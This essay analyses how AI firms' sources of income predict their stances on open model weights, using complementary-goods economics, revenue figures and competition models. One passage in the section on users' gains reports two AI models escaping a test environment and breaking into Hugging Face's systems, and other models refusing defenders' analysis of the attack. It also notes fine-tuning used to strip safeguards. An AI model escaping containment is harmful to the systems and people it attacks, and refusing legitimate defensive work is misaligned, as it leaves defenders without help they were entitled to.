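# Business models as predictors of AI firms' positions on open model weights

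## Open weights, the firms involved and what counts as a position

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer lets anyone download its weights, the numbers that the model learned in training. Some AI firms publish models this way, some keep their models on their own computers and charge for access, and several do both. The firms disagree publicly about whether the most capable models should be open, and their positions roughly follow what they sell. Firms that sell chips and computing power mostly support open weights, while the most prominent doubts come from a firm that sells access to closed models. The better this pattern holds, the more it helps predict which firms will back or oppose a given rule on AI safety.

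### Weights, APIs and open source

A language model turns a user's text into numbers, combines them with its weights through many layers of arithmetic, and turns the result into a prediction of the next piece of text. Muse Spark Open, a large model that Meta published in October 2026, has 816 billion weights, according to Patience (2026) in *Patience on AI*. Finding good values for a model's weights is expensive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. Running a finished model to produce output, which engineers call inference, costs very little each time by comparison.

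Anyone who downloads a model's weights gets the product of the developer's spending. They can run the model on their own or rented machines without asking the developer, study its internal workings and pass copies on. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on examples they choose. Fine-tuning can make a general model good at drafting contracts, or fluent in a language its developer neglected. A licence may forbid some uses, but it does not stop people who are willing to break it.

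A closed model stays on computers that the developer or a partner controls. Customers reach it through an app or an API, the paid interface that lets their software send requests and receive output. Some developers also sell fine-tuning through the API, so a customer can adapt a model without getting a copy of it. The developer sees the traffic, sets the price, and can quickly change or withdraw the model.

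People often call open-weight models "open source", but most developers share less than that term implies. A fully open-source release includes the means of making the model as well as the model itself. The DropTimes' *Editor's Pick* compares two releases from August 2026. Meta released the weights of Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0, a permissive licence. The Institute of Foundation Models released the weights of its K2 Horizon family along with the code, the training data or a detailed account of it, and snapshots of the models from partway through training. Outsiders could use and modify either, but only K2 Horizon came with much of what they would need to retrace how its makers built it.

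In a 2026 paper on the language of openness, the G7's digital and technology ministers reserve "Open Weights" for models whose licences do not restrict use, and call the rest "Weights Available". Most writers use "open-weight" for both. The wider sense is more useful for questions about income, because a free model with a restrictive licence still competes with a paid model for every customer whose use the licence permits.

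### Why publication matters for safety

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the old one. That August OpenAI published the weights of a different model, gpt-oss-120b. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares the two cases. People were downloading gpt-oss-120b more than 3 million times a month, and OpenAI had no way to recall it, whatever testers might find. Hosting sites can delete a model, which deters casual users, but anyone who kept a copy can still use and share it.

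Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it also can no longer see what people do with the model. A firm that serves a model through an API can check who its customers are, notice a pattern of abuse and close an account, but nobody can do this for a model on a private machine.

Open weights also make a model's safeguards easier to remove. Developers use separate filters to screen requests and answers, but anyone who downloads the model can leave these off. They also train the model to refuse harmful requests, but fine-tuning can reverse that training. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards, and they report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Even fine-tuning on harmless data sometimes weakens refusals unintentionally. A more promising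 defence is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this can resist harmful fine-tuning ten times better than defences added afterwards, though it may also remove some useful abilities.

The case has limits, because closed models also give way to cleverly worded prompts, and anyone who stole their weights would have the same access as someone who downloads open ones. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) add that the largest models take so much hardware and skill to run and fine-tune that mainly well-resourced groups could misuse them. The framework is joint work by Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.ai, a Chinese developer that publishes its models and so has a stake in the question. The hardware barrier is also falling, at least for running a model. Patience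 notes that Muse Spark Open works on two Mac Studios, which are desktop computers. Tse and colleagues leave out loss of control, the danger that an AI system escapes human direction, because they found no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse.

Much of the remaining argument is about marginal risk, the danger a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already pose. A model only slightly better than one already free to download adds little risk. But many small additions can amount to a large one without any single release looking like the mistake.

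### What users gain

Users of a free model pay only for the computing power to run it. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that for a firm with steady, heavy use, this can be much cheaper than paying a closed provider indefinitely.

Control may matter more to some customers than cost. With an open model, a hospital can keep its records on the premises, and a drone can carry the model on board and avoid the delay of contacting a distant data center. No supplier can raise the price or retire the version that a business depends on. Brookings gives an example from July 2026, when two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts a large share of the world's open models. Hugging Face's staff first used Claude models, from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, to help reconstruct the attack. The models refused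 much of the work because their guardrails did not distinguish between analyzing an exploit and launching one. The staff made progress with a version of Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2. Critics of open weights want guardrails of this kind that attackers cannot remove, but it is hard to see how a developer could provide them without also obstructing defenders.

Open weights also help outside researchers. Some research on how models work internally requires the weights, which an API does not expose, and independent teams can use them to check a developer's claims about its model. After the Chinese firm DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model in January 2025, safety researchers with no ties to a leading developer could study a model nearly as capable as the best of the time.

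Competition is the benefit of open weights that divides the firms. A start-up can build on a free model instead of paying to train its own, and closed providers have to justify their prices against a free alternative. This benefits buyers and the firms that sell what the free model runs on, but not the providers whose prices fall.

### The firms by source of income

Chip makers such as Nvidia and AMD are the clearest group. Nvidia took in $115.8 billion in the quarter that ended in October 2026, of which $107.6 billion, or 93%, came from its data center business. Models and chips are complements, meaning each is worth more when the other is cheap or plentiful, so a chip maker has reason to want models everywhere. It has much less reason to want closed models to fail. Of Nvidia's data center revenue, $60.1 billion came from "hyperscale" customers, the largest cloud and internet companies (secwatch.observer,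 *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY*, 2026), several of which build or serve closed models.

Cloud and hosting firms rent out computers, and often the models on them. CoreWeave does little else. Amazon is harder to classify because it sells more through its shops than through its cloud division, but a change in the price of models would affect the cloud division first.

Meta and Google make most of their money from advertising in free applications. For such a firm, a model is mainly a component of other products. Patience observes that in October 2026 Meta had one model to sell, the closed Muse Wonder, and one to give away, Muse Spark Open, and made no money directly from either.

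OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to models through subscriptions and APIs, and they have the most to lose if a free model is good enough. Mistral in France and DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai in China are also primarily model developers, but they publish weights. According to Brookings, open-weight start-ups earn money from freely available models by adapting them to customers' needs, hosting them, or building agents that carry out tasks inside a company.

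Several firms fall into more than one group, and some own parts of each other. Google runs a cloud business and sells access to its Gemini models. It also reportedly owns about 14% of Anthropic, and Anthropic has reportedly agreed to pay SpaceX about $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity through 2029, according to the news site State of AI. SpaceX has an AI business of its own. Amazon is Anthropic's largest investor, according to State of AI's *Everyone Signed the Open-Weights Letter Except Anthropic* (2026). Nvidia, a chip maker, has agreed to buy Hugging Face, which would add hosting to its business. A firm's main source of income is therefore only a first approximation of what matters, which is its revenue exposure, or how much of its income would rise or fall if capable models were free to download.

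### Three kinds of position

"Supporting open weights" can mean at least three things. A firm can publish the weights of its own models, or defend the legal freedom of others to publish theirs. It can also lobby on rules that affect the value of open weights without mentioning them, such as export controls on chips, mandatory safety tests, or limits on distillation (training one model on the outputs of another).

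A firm can campaign for open models without having a leading one of its own. In July 2026 Nvidia led an industry letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which urged Washington not to restrict open models. Nvidia does publish models, and its best, Nemotron 3 Ultra, had scored 47.7 on a general index of capability in June, according to Artificial Analysis' *NVIDIA Nemotron 3 Ultra released* (2026). That was the top score for an American open-weight model, but Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 53.9 and the strongest closed model of the time, Anthropic's Opus 4.8, scored 61, as The Decoder's *Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra becomes the smartest open US model* reported. The most capable open models that Nvidia was defending were therefore made by other firms. A chip maker can still profit from those models, because their users need chips, but Nvidia may also want a leading model of its own.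 In August, according to Tao (2026), in *Nvidia’s $6b open-weight push highlights China’s AI pressure*, the Wall Street Journal reported that Nvidia was paying $6 billion to license technology from the start-up Poolside and build an open-weight model that could compete with the Chinese ones.

A firm can also decline to publish its weights and still oppose a ban. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, did not sign the letter and keeps Claude closed. Yet in a statement that same month he called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and wrote that his company had never advocated a ban. He supports tighter chip controls, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Such a testing rule could still weigh more heavily on open models, since their developers cannot count on filters and monitoring to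 make up for a worrying result. Whether that is a flaw in the rule or an accurate reading of the risk depends on the safety case above, and a firm's support for the rule does not show which view the firm holds.

The three kinds of position also differ in how much a firm gives up by taking them. Signing a letter requires almost no sacrifice, while publishing a frontier model permanently gives away something the firm could have sold. When a firm's statements and releases conflict, the releases are better evidence of what it is willing to give up.

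### The claim, and what would count against it

The claim under test comes from Axios' July 2026 report *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*: "How a company makes money can help predict its position" on open weights. By this reasoning, firms that would earn more if capable models were free should favour openness more than firms that would earn less. Because the claim is only about prediction, it could be true even if every executive involved were sincere.

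The claim would be weakened if firms with similar income took opposite positions. In an early case of this, OpenAI and Google signed the July letter and Anthropic did not, although, as Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) points out, all three still depend on selling closed models. The claim could also be weakened if firms switched position while their income stayed the same, or kept their position after their income changed. A firm that repeatedly acted against its own revenue interests at real cost would also be evidence against it. The claim would be much less interesting if something else, such as a firm's nationality or its place in the capability race, predicted positions just as well.

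Some firms fall into more than one group, so an observer can use their business models to explain whichever position they take. If Google backs open weights, the observer can point to its advertising and cloud income, and if it opposes them, to Gemini subscriptions and its stake in Anthropic. The test is fair only if the observer decides which income counts before looking at what the firm did. For firms like Google and Amazon, the resulting prediction may be weak.

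## How the theory of complementary goods predicts a firm's position

Predicting a firm's position from its income requires knowing which products gain and which lose when capable models become free. In the economics of complementary goods, a free model is a complement to the chips that run it, since buyers need both, and a substitute for paid models. It should therefore raise demand for the chips and lower demand for paid models.

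### Spolsky's letter and IBM's free software

The best-known statement of the idea among programmers is Joel on Software's *Strategy Letter V* (2002), an essay by Joel Spolsky, a former product manager at Microsoft. Spolsky wanted to explain why large, profit-seeking companies were paying programmers to write software that anyone could copy. He started from the textbook principle that when the price of a good falls, demand for its complements rises. If flights to Miami get cheaper, more people need a hotel room there. A firm therefore wants its product's complements to be as cheap as possible. The lowest price that can last is the commodity price, which appears when many sellers offer goods that buyers cannot tell apart. Spolsky concluded that "smart companies try to commoditize their products' complements." Gwern, in *Laws of Tech*, thinks he probably got the idea from *Information Rules*,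 a 1999 book by the economists Carl Shapiro and Hal Varian.

IBM's support for open-source software is a close precedent for open-weight AI. Around 2000, IBM began spending heavily on open-source software, including the operating system Linux, although it also sold its own software. Spolsky's explanation was that IBM was becoming a consulting company. Consulting is a complement of business software, because customers that install a large program usually need help with it, and they have more to spend on that help if the program is free. RedMonk (2006), a firm of software analysts, relayed a similar list of motives: to undermine Microsoft, to draw customers into services, and to lead them from free programs to more expensive ones. The first motive differs from the other two because a firm can want a rival's product to become free even if it sells no complement to that product.

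Some of Spolsky's cases fit the theory badly. Sun Microsystems made computers, so it had reason to want cheap software and distinctive hardware. It did pay for free software, but it also promoted Java, which let the same program run on any maker's machine and so made computers more interchangeable. Spolsky put this down to Sun's hatred of Microsoft. He may have been right, but the theory can't be tested if every case that contradicts it is explained by emotion.

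Netscape's release of its browser code fit the theory, since Netscape sold server software that worked with browsers. But Spolsky thought it more likely that the managers had gone along with their programmers, who happened to choose a scheme that suited the company. So a firm can act in its commercial interest without anyone there having worked out what that interest is.

Spolsky also thought that software could easily make hardware interchangeable, but that hardware makers would find it very hard to do the same to software, because users get attached to small details of a program. This seems to count against applying his rule to chips and models. Rickard argues in *Commoditizing Your Complements in the Cloud Era* that cloud computing has reversed that asymmetry. Language models are probably easier to swap than office programs were, because they all accept ordinary text. According to 鲍's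 *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*, a Chinese-language report on Amazon's October 2026 investor call, chief executive Andy Jassy said he expected six to eight comparable frontier models within two or three years. He also expected most companies to use several of them, sometimes in a single application. Jassy has a stake in this forecast, because Amazon's Bedrock service earns money by offering many models side by side.

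### Cournot's two monopolists

The mathematics of complementary goods dates back to 1838, when the French mathematician Augustin Cournot, in *Researches into the Mathematical Principles of the Theory of Wealth*, imagined that copper and zinc were useful only for making brass. One monopolist owned all the copper and another all the zinc, and each set the price that earned it the most. Cournot proved that brass would always cost more than if one owner controlled both metals.

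The reason is that each seller ignores the losses its price increases cause the other. When the copper owner raises its price, it keeps all of the extra revenue on each kilogram, but brass sales fall and the zinc owner shares the loss. The zinc owner sets its price the same way, so both prices end up too high to maximize the sellers' combined profit. If the two merged, they would earn more and buyers would pay less. Mergers between sellers of the *same* good usually make buyers pay more.

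Economists now call this double marginalization. *Doubling Back on Double Marginalization*, a CESifo working paper, traces it to Cournot's chapter, though economists most often cite Spengler's informal 1950 paper. According to the *Introduction to Chapters VII and IX of Augustin Cournot*, the idea still appears in European guidelines on mergers between firms that do not compete directly, which refer to a "Cournot effect".

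### The example with a model and compute

In this version of the example, a model and computing power replace copper and zinc. Buyers need one unit of each, and the number of pairs they buy, Q, is 100 minus the sum of the two prices. Each unit of compute costs its seller 10 to provide, while another copy of the model costs nothing.

Suppose two separate firms sell the model and the compute. With demand of this kind, a seller earns most by pricing halfway between its own cost and the price at which sales would stop. If compute is priced at 40, sales of the model stop at 60, so the developer, whose cost is 0, charges 30. If the model is priced at 30, sales of compute stop at 70, so the compute seller, whose cost is 10, charges 40. These are the only two prices that are each the best response to the other. Buyers pay 70 in total and take 30 units. Each firm makes 30 per unit after costs, so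 each earns 30 × 30 = 900.

If the developer publishes the weights, the model becomes free. Buyers will now purchase compute at any price below 100, so the compute seller's most profitable price is 55, halfway between its cost of 10 and 100. That is more than it charged before, but buyers pay less in total and take 45 units. The compute seller earns 45 × 45 = 2,025, a gain of 1,125, and the developer loses its 900.

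If one firm owns both layers, its best total price is again 55, and it earns 2,025 however it divides that price between the model and the compute. Giving the model away therefore doesn't change its profit.

| | Model price | Compute price | Units sold | Developer's profit | Compute seller's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate sellers | 30 | 40 | 30 | 900 | 900 |
| Free model | 0 | 55 | 45 | 0 | 2,025 |
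| One owner of both | Any split that adds up to 55 | Any split that adds up to 55 | 45 | 2,025 combined | 2,025 combined |

Suppose a developer also owns part of a compute business and receives a share *s* of the compute seller's profit. Publishing the model then brings it 1,125*s* and costs it 900, so it gains only if *s* is above 0.8. This threshold holds for any straight-line demand when sellers set their prices at the same time, because the compute seller gains five for every four that the developer loses. If the developer sets its price first, the threshold falls to two thirds, which is still most of the compute business.

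Even these thresholds overstate the case for publication, because they compare it only with keeping the price the developer would charge if it had no stake in compute. A developer with a stake would do better to cut the price. At *s* = 0.8, when both sellers set prices at the same time, the developer's best price is about 8, which earns it about 1,674, compared with 1,620 from giving the model away. In this example, some positive price earns more than a price of zero for every *s* below 1. Owning part of a compute business is therefore a reason to sell a model cheaply, but does not by itself justify publishing it.

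The result is quite different for a compute seller that owns part of a developer. With a 14% stake, the share of Anthropic that Google reportedly holds, the seller loses 126 through its stake and gains 1,125 through its own sales if the model becomes free. No stake is large enough to reverse its preference for a free model, because its own sales then earn 2,025, the most that the two layers can earn together. Investments in closed developers should therefore weaken a chip maker's support for open weights without turning it into opposition, at least under the example's assumptions.

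### What the example leaves out

The largest omission is competition in compute. If many clouds competed so hard that compute sold at its cost of 10, a free model would raise sales to 90 units, but buyers would get the whole benefit and the clouds would still earn nothing. A developer with a closed model could then charge 45 and earn 2,025 by itself. The profit goes to whichever layer has the least competition, so developers have as much reason to want cheap compute as compute sellers have to want cheap models.

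Judging by margins, Nvidia is better placed to gain from free models than the cloud providers that buy its chips. Its operating income was 67% of its revenue in the quarter to October 2026, based on its reported figures. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, had an operating margin of 39% in the quarter to September, according to Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026). Both margins are high, but a chip maker with few rivals can expect to keep more of the gain.

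Capacity is also limited, unlike in the example, where the compute seller can supply as much as buyers want. In *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*, D'Innocenzio (2026) quotes Jassy telling investors that Amazon was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds and that customers were "gobbling it up". According to 鲍, AWS also had $578 billion of orders on its books. A cloud provider that can already sell everything it installs gains less from another source of demand, at least until it has built more capacity.

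The example also starts with a model that already exists. Someone has to pay to train the next one, and few developers will if they all expect to earn nothing from their models. A compute seller that wants free models has to rely on others to keep paying for the training or pay for it itself, as Nvidia has begun to do.

Closed developers are also among the compute sellers' best customers. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent 251% of its revenue on compute and infrastructure in the first quarter of 2025, with investors covering the gap. By the second quarter of 2026 the figure was 48%. In the example, the compute seller would prefer a free model even if the developer handed over its entire profit of 900, because the seller would earn 2,025 with the free model and only 1,800 with the developer's profit added to its own. But a developer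 that spends more than it earns can be worth more to a chip maker than the free model that would replace it. This complication gives compute sellers their strongest commercial reason to protect closed developers.

A developer can charge 30 only while nobody offers a comparable model for less. If a rival already gives one away, the developer loses little by publishing its own. Its incentive to publish therefore depends on whether it is ahead of or behind its rivals, as well as on its business model.

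Free models also have costs for their users. In his Joel on Software letter, Spolsky objected to people who treated Linux as costless, because economists count the time users spend installing and learning a product as part of its price. A company that runs an open model needs machines and people who know how to operate them. Many customers will pay a developer to avoid the trouble, so the developer would probably lose less than its whole 900, though how much less is unclear. In *Who Will Make Money on AI?*, a paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Gertz and Kilcrease (2026) consider it highly uncertain how the market will split between open and closed models, and how much of it will settle for cheap models that are merely good enough.

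### What the firms sell

Nvidia's case is simple because nearly all of its revenue comes from data center products. Revenue from customers other than the largest cloud and internet companies, including smaller AI clouds and industrial businesses, grew 195% in a year to $47.5 billion in the latest quarter, according to secwatch.observer. Few of these customers have their own frontier model, so they are natural users of open ones. Their spending shows how much Nvidia has to gain from customers other than the leading developers, though it doesn't prove that open models caused the growth.

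Amazon belongs with the compute sellers because most of its profit comes from its cloud division, AWS, and profit is a better guide than sales to what a company will defend. By the figures in Xinhua's report, AWS brought in $46.0 billion of Amazon's $201.9 billion in sales in the third quarter of 2026, or 23%, and advertising brought in another 10%. But AWS earned $17.8 billion in operating income, or 63% of the $28.1 billion that Amazon (2026) reported for the whole company. Amazon may soon resemble Nvidia more closely, too, because it plans to start selling its own AI chips outside AWS in late 2027.

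Microsoft's position is harder to predict. Its Azure platform, which rents out computing, brought in $33.2 billion of the company's $92.3 billion in revenue in the quarter to September 2026, or 36%, according to Xinhua's *Microsoft's quarterly revenue rises 19 pct, net income up 32 pct* (2026). Much of the rest comes from subscriptions to software such as Microsoft 365. A free model is a complement to Azure but closer to an input for the software business, since Microsoft can build it into its programs without paying another developer. Both businesses benefit when others publish models, but neither gives Microsoft an obvious reason to publish its own.

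Advertising brought in about 98% of Meta's revenue in 2024 and about 76% of that of Alphabet, Google's parent company, according to their annual reports. Google Cloud accounted for another 12% of Alphabet's revenue, a share that has probably grown since. Companies that sell advertising do not fit Cournot's theory well, because they use models mostly inside their own business, to choose which advertisements people see and to improve the free services that carry them. Gertz and Kilcrease class this as internal use, which earns money only indirectly.

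An advertiser that publishes a model gives up little revenue, because it was not selling the model. It also gains little directly, though outsiders may improve the model, and a free model may weaken a competitor that depends on selling one, the motive RedMonk listed first for IBM. But rival advertisers can use the model too. The theory implies that publishing costs Meta little revenue, but it does not show that publishing is worthwhile. Once Meta has a model to sell, publishing could also reduce those sales.

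Alphabet is in all of these businesses. It sells advertising, rents out computers and charges for Gemini. According to D'Innocenzio, it spent more than $51 billion on property and equipment in one quarter of 2026. The more computing capacity it builds, the more customers it needs, whichever model they run. But if Gemini's weights were open, customers could also run it on other companies' computers. The integrated firm in the example is indifferent to publishing its weights only because it has no rivals in compute, whereas Google Cloud has several.

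Anthropic has almost nothing to offset a fall in the price of models. Rijo reports that its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, all from subscriptions and metered use of its models, and that it has never sold an advertisement. About 80% of its revenue came from business products, according to City AM's *Anthropic files for IPO as race with OpenAI heats up*. Businesses are more likely than consumers to have the staff to run an open model themselves. Fried (2026) points out in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* that many of Anthropic's customers pay by use and can leave quickly, while its own contracts for compute run for years and include minimum payments. She puts those commitments at almost $650 billion; Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts them at roughly $800 billion. A firm in this position would find it hard to cut costs if a free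 model took its customers.

Anthropic's first-half revenue was about 14 times what it had been a year earlier, even though capable open models were available throughout that time. The risk to its business comes from what open models may become, so a prediction about its behaviour assumes that its managers look ahead.

OpenAI earns its money in much the same way, so the theory makes the same prediction for it. According to Axios, restricting open models could also hurt the two firms by making AI more expensive and slowing its adoption. A company that learns to use AI with a free model may later pay for a better one. This effect would soften the closed developers' opposition, but it would have to be large to outweigh the harm from a free substitute for their main product.

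### Who owns part of whom

Nvidia spent $58.1 billion on other companies' stock in the nine months to October 2026, nearly 12 times as much as in the same period a year earlier. These companies include OpenAI and Anthropic (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies’ stock in 9 months*). *Nvidia equity investments hit $99bn in two years* (Dina, 2026) reports that about half of the $99 billion portfolio was in private companies and that many of the firms in it buy Nvidia's chips. James Kisner, an analyst Osmonbekov interviewed, calls Nvidia "double exposed" because a slump in AI spending would reduce both its chip sales and the value of its shares in customers.

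A shift from closed to open models would lower the value of Nvidia's stakes in closed developers, but unlike a slump, it would leave Nvidia's chips in use, running the replacement models. The stakes are also small beside the main business, with $1.8 billion in net gains in the latest quarter compared with $77.5 billion in operating income. Osmonbekov reports that Nvidia also has $32 billion in future commitments to smaller clouds that rent out its chips, and has guaranteed $118 billion of other companies' credit. Those commitments give it another reason to want its chips in use, regardless of who made the model.

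Amazon's investment in Anthropic added $9.5 billion to its pretax income in the third quarter of 2025, when AWS earned $11.4 billion. Amazon said its net income fell a year later mainly because it had no similar gain. Such gains reflect a higher valuation of Anthropic, and they could turn into losses if investors decided that free models were good enough. Microsoft's investment in OpenAI has had a less regular effect, with a net loss of $3.09 billion in one quarter and a net gain of $207 million in the same quarter a year later. Neither figure is a good estimate of how much Microsoft would lose if OpenAI's models had to compete with free ones.

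The clouds also earn money by reselling closed models. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and Fried notes that the three companies collect a platform fee as well as payment for the computing. If a customer replaces Claude with an open model, the cloud loses the fee but keeps the computing revenue, unless the customer runs the open model on its own machines. Nvidia can sell chips in either case. This is another reason to expect the clouds to support open weights less strongly than the chip makers do.

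These holdings are better evidence of the investors' incentives than of Anthropic's. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public, strategic business partners are the main holders of its Class N shares, which carry almost no voting rights. These partners profit if Anthropic does well, but they cannot use those shares to vote for a change in its policy on open weights.

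Anthropic also depends on the compute sellers as a customer. By Rijo's count, it owes Amazon, Google and Microsoft at least $269 billion for computing. Its payments to SpaceX, earlier put at $1.25 billion a month, may now reach $3.1 billion a month, though either side can cancel with 90 days' notice. These suppliers all have reason to want Anthropic to stay solvent. If they still support open weights, they presumably expect to gain more from wider use of AI than they would lose from a weaker Anthropic.

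### Predictions from income alone

The predictions below do not use anything the firms have said or done about open weights. If a company makes most of its sales in one business and most of its profit in another, the prediction is based on the more profitable business. The table treats a firm's own models separately from other firms' models, because a cloud provider can gain when another firm publishes a model but lose when it publishes one of its own that rival providers can host.

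The prediction for Nvidia fails if Nvidia asks for limits on open weights or stays silent. The predictions for OpenAI and Anthropic fail if the firms defend open frontier models or publish their own best ones. Their silence would be consistent with their incentives, since a firm that attacks a popular free product may lose customers and political goodwill. The theory also predicts that closed developers will favour limits on distillation, even though it brings them some revenue. Fried reports that Anthropic attributes 5% to 7% of its revenue to customers who broke its rules, and that some outside experts suspect much of this came from distillation. An "ambiguous" entry cannot fail, so it counts neither for nor against the theory.

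| Firm | Income behind the prediction | Other firms' open models | Its own best model | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Data center products, 93% of revenue | Strong support | Publish, since it sells chips | High; its stakes in closed developers are too small to reverse this |
| Amazon | Cloud, 63% of operating income | Support | Ambiguous: it has little model income to lose, but rival clouds could host the model | Medium; fees from closed models and its stake in Anthropic pull the other way |
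| Microsoft | Azure, 36% of revenue, plus subscription software | Mild support | Ambiguous: there is no obvious gain from publishing | Low; it is an integrated cloud with a large interest in OpenAI |
| Alphabet | Advertising, about 76% of revenue in 2024, plus cloud and Gemini | Ambiguous: its cloud gains and Gemini loses | Keep closed, since it sells access | Low; it is an integrated cloud, an advertiser and an investor in Anthropic |
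| Meta | Advertising, about 98% of revenue in 2024 | Support, since free models cut its costs and weaken rivals | Ambiguous: publishing costs little until it sells models, then the incentive reverses | Medium on other firms' models, low on its own |
| OpenAI | Access to closed models | Opposition or silence | Keep closed | High |
| Anthropic | Access to closed models, all of its reported revenue | Opposition or silence | Keep closed | High |

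## How competitive rank changes the incentive to release weights

If two firms sell access to their models, the one whose model is a year behind gives up less by publishing its weights than the one with the best model in the world, and it may gain more. A prediction based only on the firms' source of income would treat them alike.

### Why a trailing firm might publish

Customers will pay a premium for the best model but much less for one that trails it, so a developer in fifth place loses little revenue by giving its model away. It gains users who would never have paid, and some of them find faults, write supporting software or train better versions. The release also gives the leader's customers a free alternative, which limits what the leader can charge. A leader that published its own best model would gain users and improvements too, but it would bear most of the resulting loss in revenue.

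Lambardi's *Software Innovation and the Open Source threat* (2009) describes how IBM did something like this in 2001. IBM's programming tool VisualAge was losing to Microsoft's Visual Studio, so IBM donated $40 million worth of code to start the open-source project Eclipse. Outside programmers adopted and improved Eclipse, IBM sold extra tools that worked with it, and Microsoft had to offer a free, stripped-down version of its own product.

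In Lambardi's model of such a contest, a leader and a follower each sell a basic program and an add-on such as support. Some customers need only the program, and the rest need both. The leader chooses how much to invest in its program. The follower sees this, decides whether to open its own program, and then chooses how much to invest. Then both set prices. An open program is free to customers, but its owner can still sell the add-on, and volunteers do part of the development.

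If both programs are closed and equally good, each sells for 1 and takes half the market. If the leader's program is better by 1.5, half the gap that would drive the follower out, the follower's price and market share both halve, and its revenue falls to a quarter. The further the follower falls behind, the less revenue it gives up by opening its program, and beyond a certain gap the volunteers' help is worth more than that revenue.

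Opening also lowers the leader's price for the basic program, but by less when the gap is wide. The price falls from 1 to 0.5 when the programs are equally good, but only from 1.5 to 1.25 when the leader is 1.5 ahead. The follower is most willing to open when the gap is wide, which is also when opening hurts the leader least.

Lambardi also finds that a leader may invest less so that the follower stays just close enough to prefer remaining closed. That result depends on having only two firms, since an AI leader that slowed down for this reason would risk losing to a third. The argument for opening also requires that the follower has something else to sell and that outsiders want to help. In 2007 the chief executive of SAP, which sells business management software, dismissed the open-source threat, arguing that nobody writes that kind of program for fun.

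### Whether free models lower the leader's price

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that open models cost 90% less than closed models of the same capability. Open models may also hold down closed models' prices without winning many customers, because buyers can bargain by threatening to switch. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) cites industry reports that DeepSeek has "anchored" API prices in China since early 2025, even for customers who never switched to it.

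*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), a study of inference prices, finds that closed competitors cut their prices after each major open release. It also finds that prices fell 600-fold overall, so some of those cuts would probably have happened without the open releases.

The leaders have still kept much of their advantage. Nagle and Yue (2025) found that closed models handled about 80% of the text on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, at six times the average price of open ones. OpenRouter carries just under 1% of all paid inference, and its customers can switch models easily, so closed models may do even better elsewhere. Not every open release undercuts existing prices, either. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) describes the July 2026 release of Moonshot's Kimi K3 as adding another credible supplier at an existing price, rather than a cheaper technology.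 A trailing firm can probably put some pressure on the leader's price, but it is unlikely to take most of the leader's customers.

### How publication helps rivals

Releasing weights can also help a firm's rivals, who can download them too. If the second-place firm releases its weights, the third-place firm can start from them and pull ahead. Digitimes and eWeek's *‘Avocado’ Marks Meta’s Pivot From Open Source*, both citing CNBC, report concern inside Meta that Chinese developers had built on the design of its Llama models.

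The objection that releasing weights helps rivals is weakest for a firm that is far behind, since its model contains little that rivals lack. It is stronger for a firm close to the front, which may also expect to take the lead soon. Such a firm can release a closed model's weights later but cannot take back weights it has already released, so waiting has some value when ranks change quickly.

Foster (2025), in *Openness in AI and downstream governance*, expects openness to last because he traces it to competition for technological leadership. As long as firms compete for the lead, some will be behind. Whether a trailing firm releases its weights depends on how much it gains from outsiders' work compared with what it could charge for access.

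### A firm with its own applications

*Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025) models a technology firm's decision whether to release a language model. The firm owns some share of all the applications that could use one, and other companies own the rest. Its model is at least as good as the best open one, and in each period the firm either publishes the model permanently or keeps it closed and sells access. The other companies then use whichever model brings them the most profit.

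The main assumption is that use improves a model. If the firm releases its weights, everyone's computing work improves its model, so its own applications earn more. If it keeps the model closed, it collects fees, but companies that decline to pay will use and improve the open alternative. A closed firm that expects to stay closed therefore charges less than the price that would maximize its revenue today.

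Habibi proves that a firm does better to publish its weights when its lead over the best open model is below a threshold, because outsiders would pay little for access. Above the threshold, the access fees are worth more than the help the firm would get from outsiders by publishing.

The incentive to publish also depends on how many applications the firm owns, and is strongest at an intermediate number. A firm with few applications has little use for a better model and wants the fees. If the firm owns most of the applications, its own use supplies most of the improvement, so outsiders add little. Habibi gives no realistic figure for the intermediate number because the parameter values behind this result are only illustrative.

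Patent filings give a rough idea of where real firms stand. Habibi counted the technical categories that appear in filings involving text generation, and found that IBM's filings covered 25% of the categories, Google's 13%, Microsoft's 12% and Meta's 11%. This suggests that even the largest companies own a modest share of the possible applications, so perhaps no firm has reached the declining half of the curve yet. But patents are a poor measure of how much a firm uses models, since a company like Meta could run them throughout its advertising business without patenting much.

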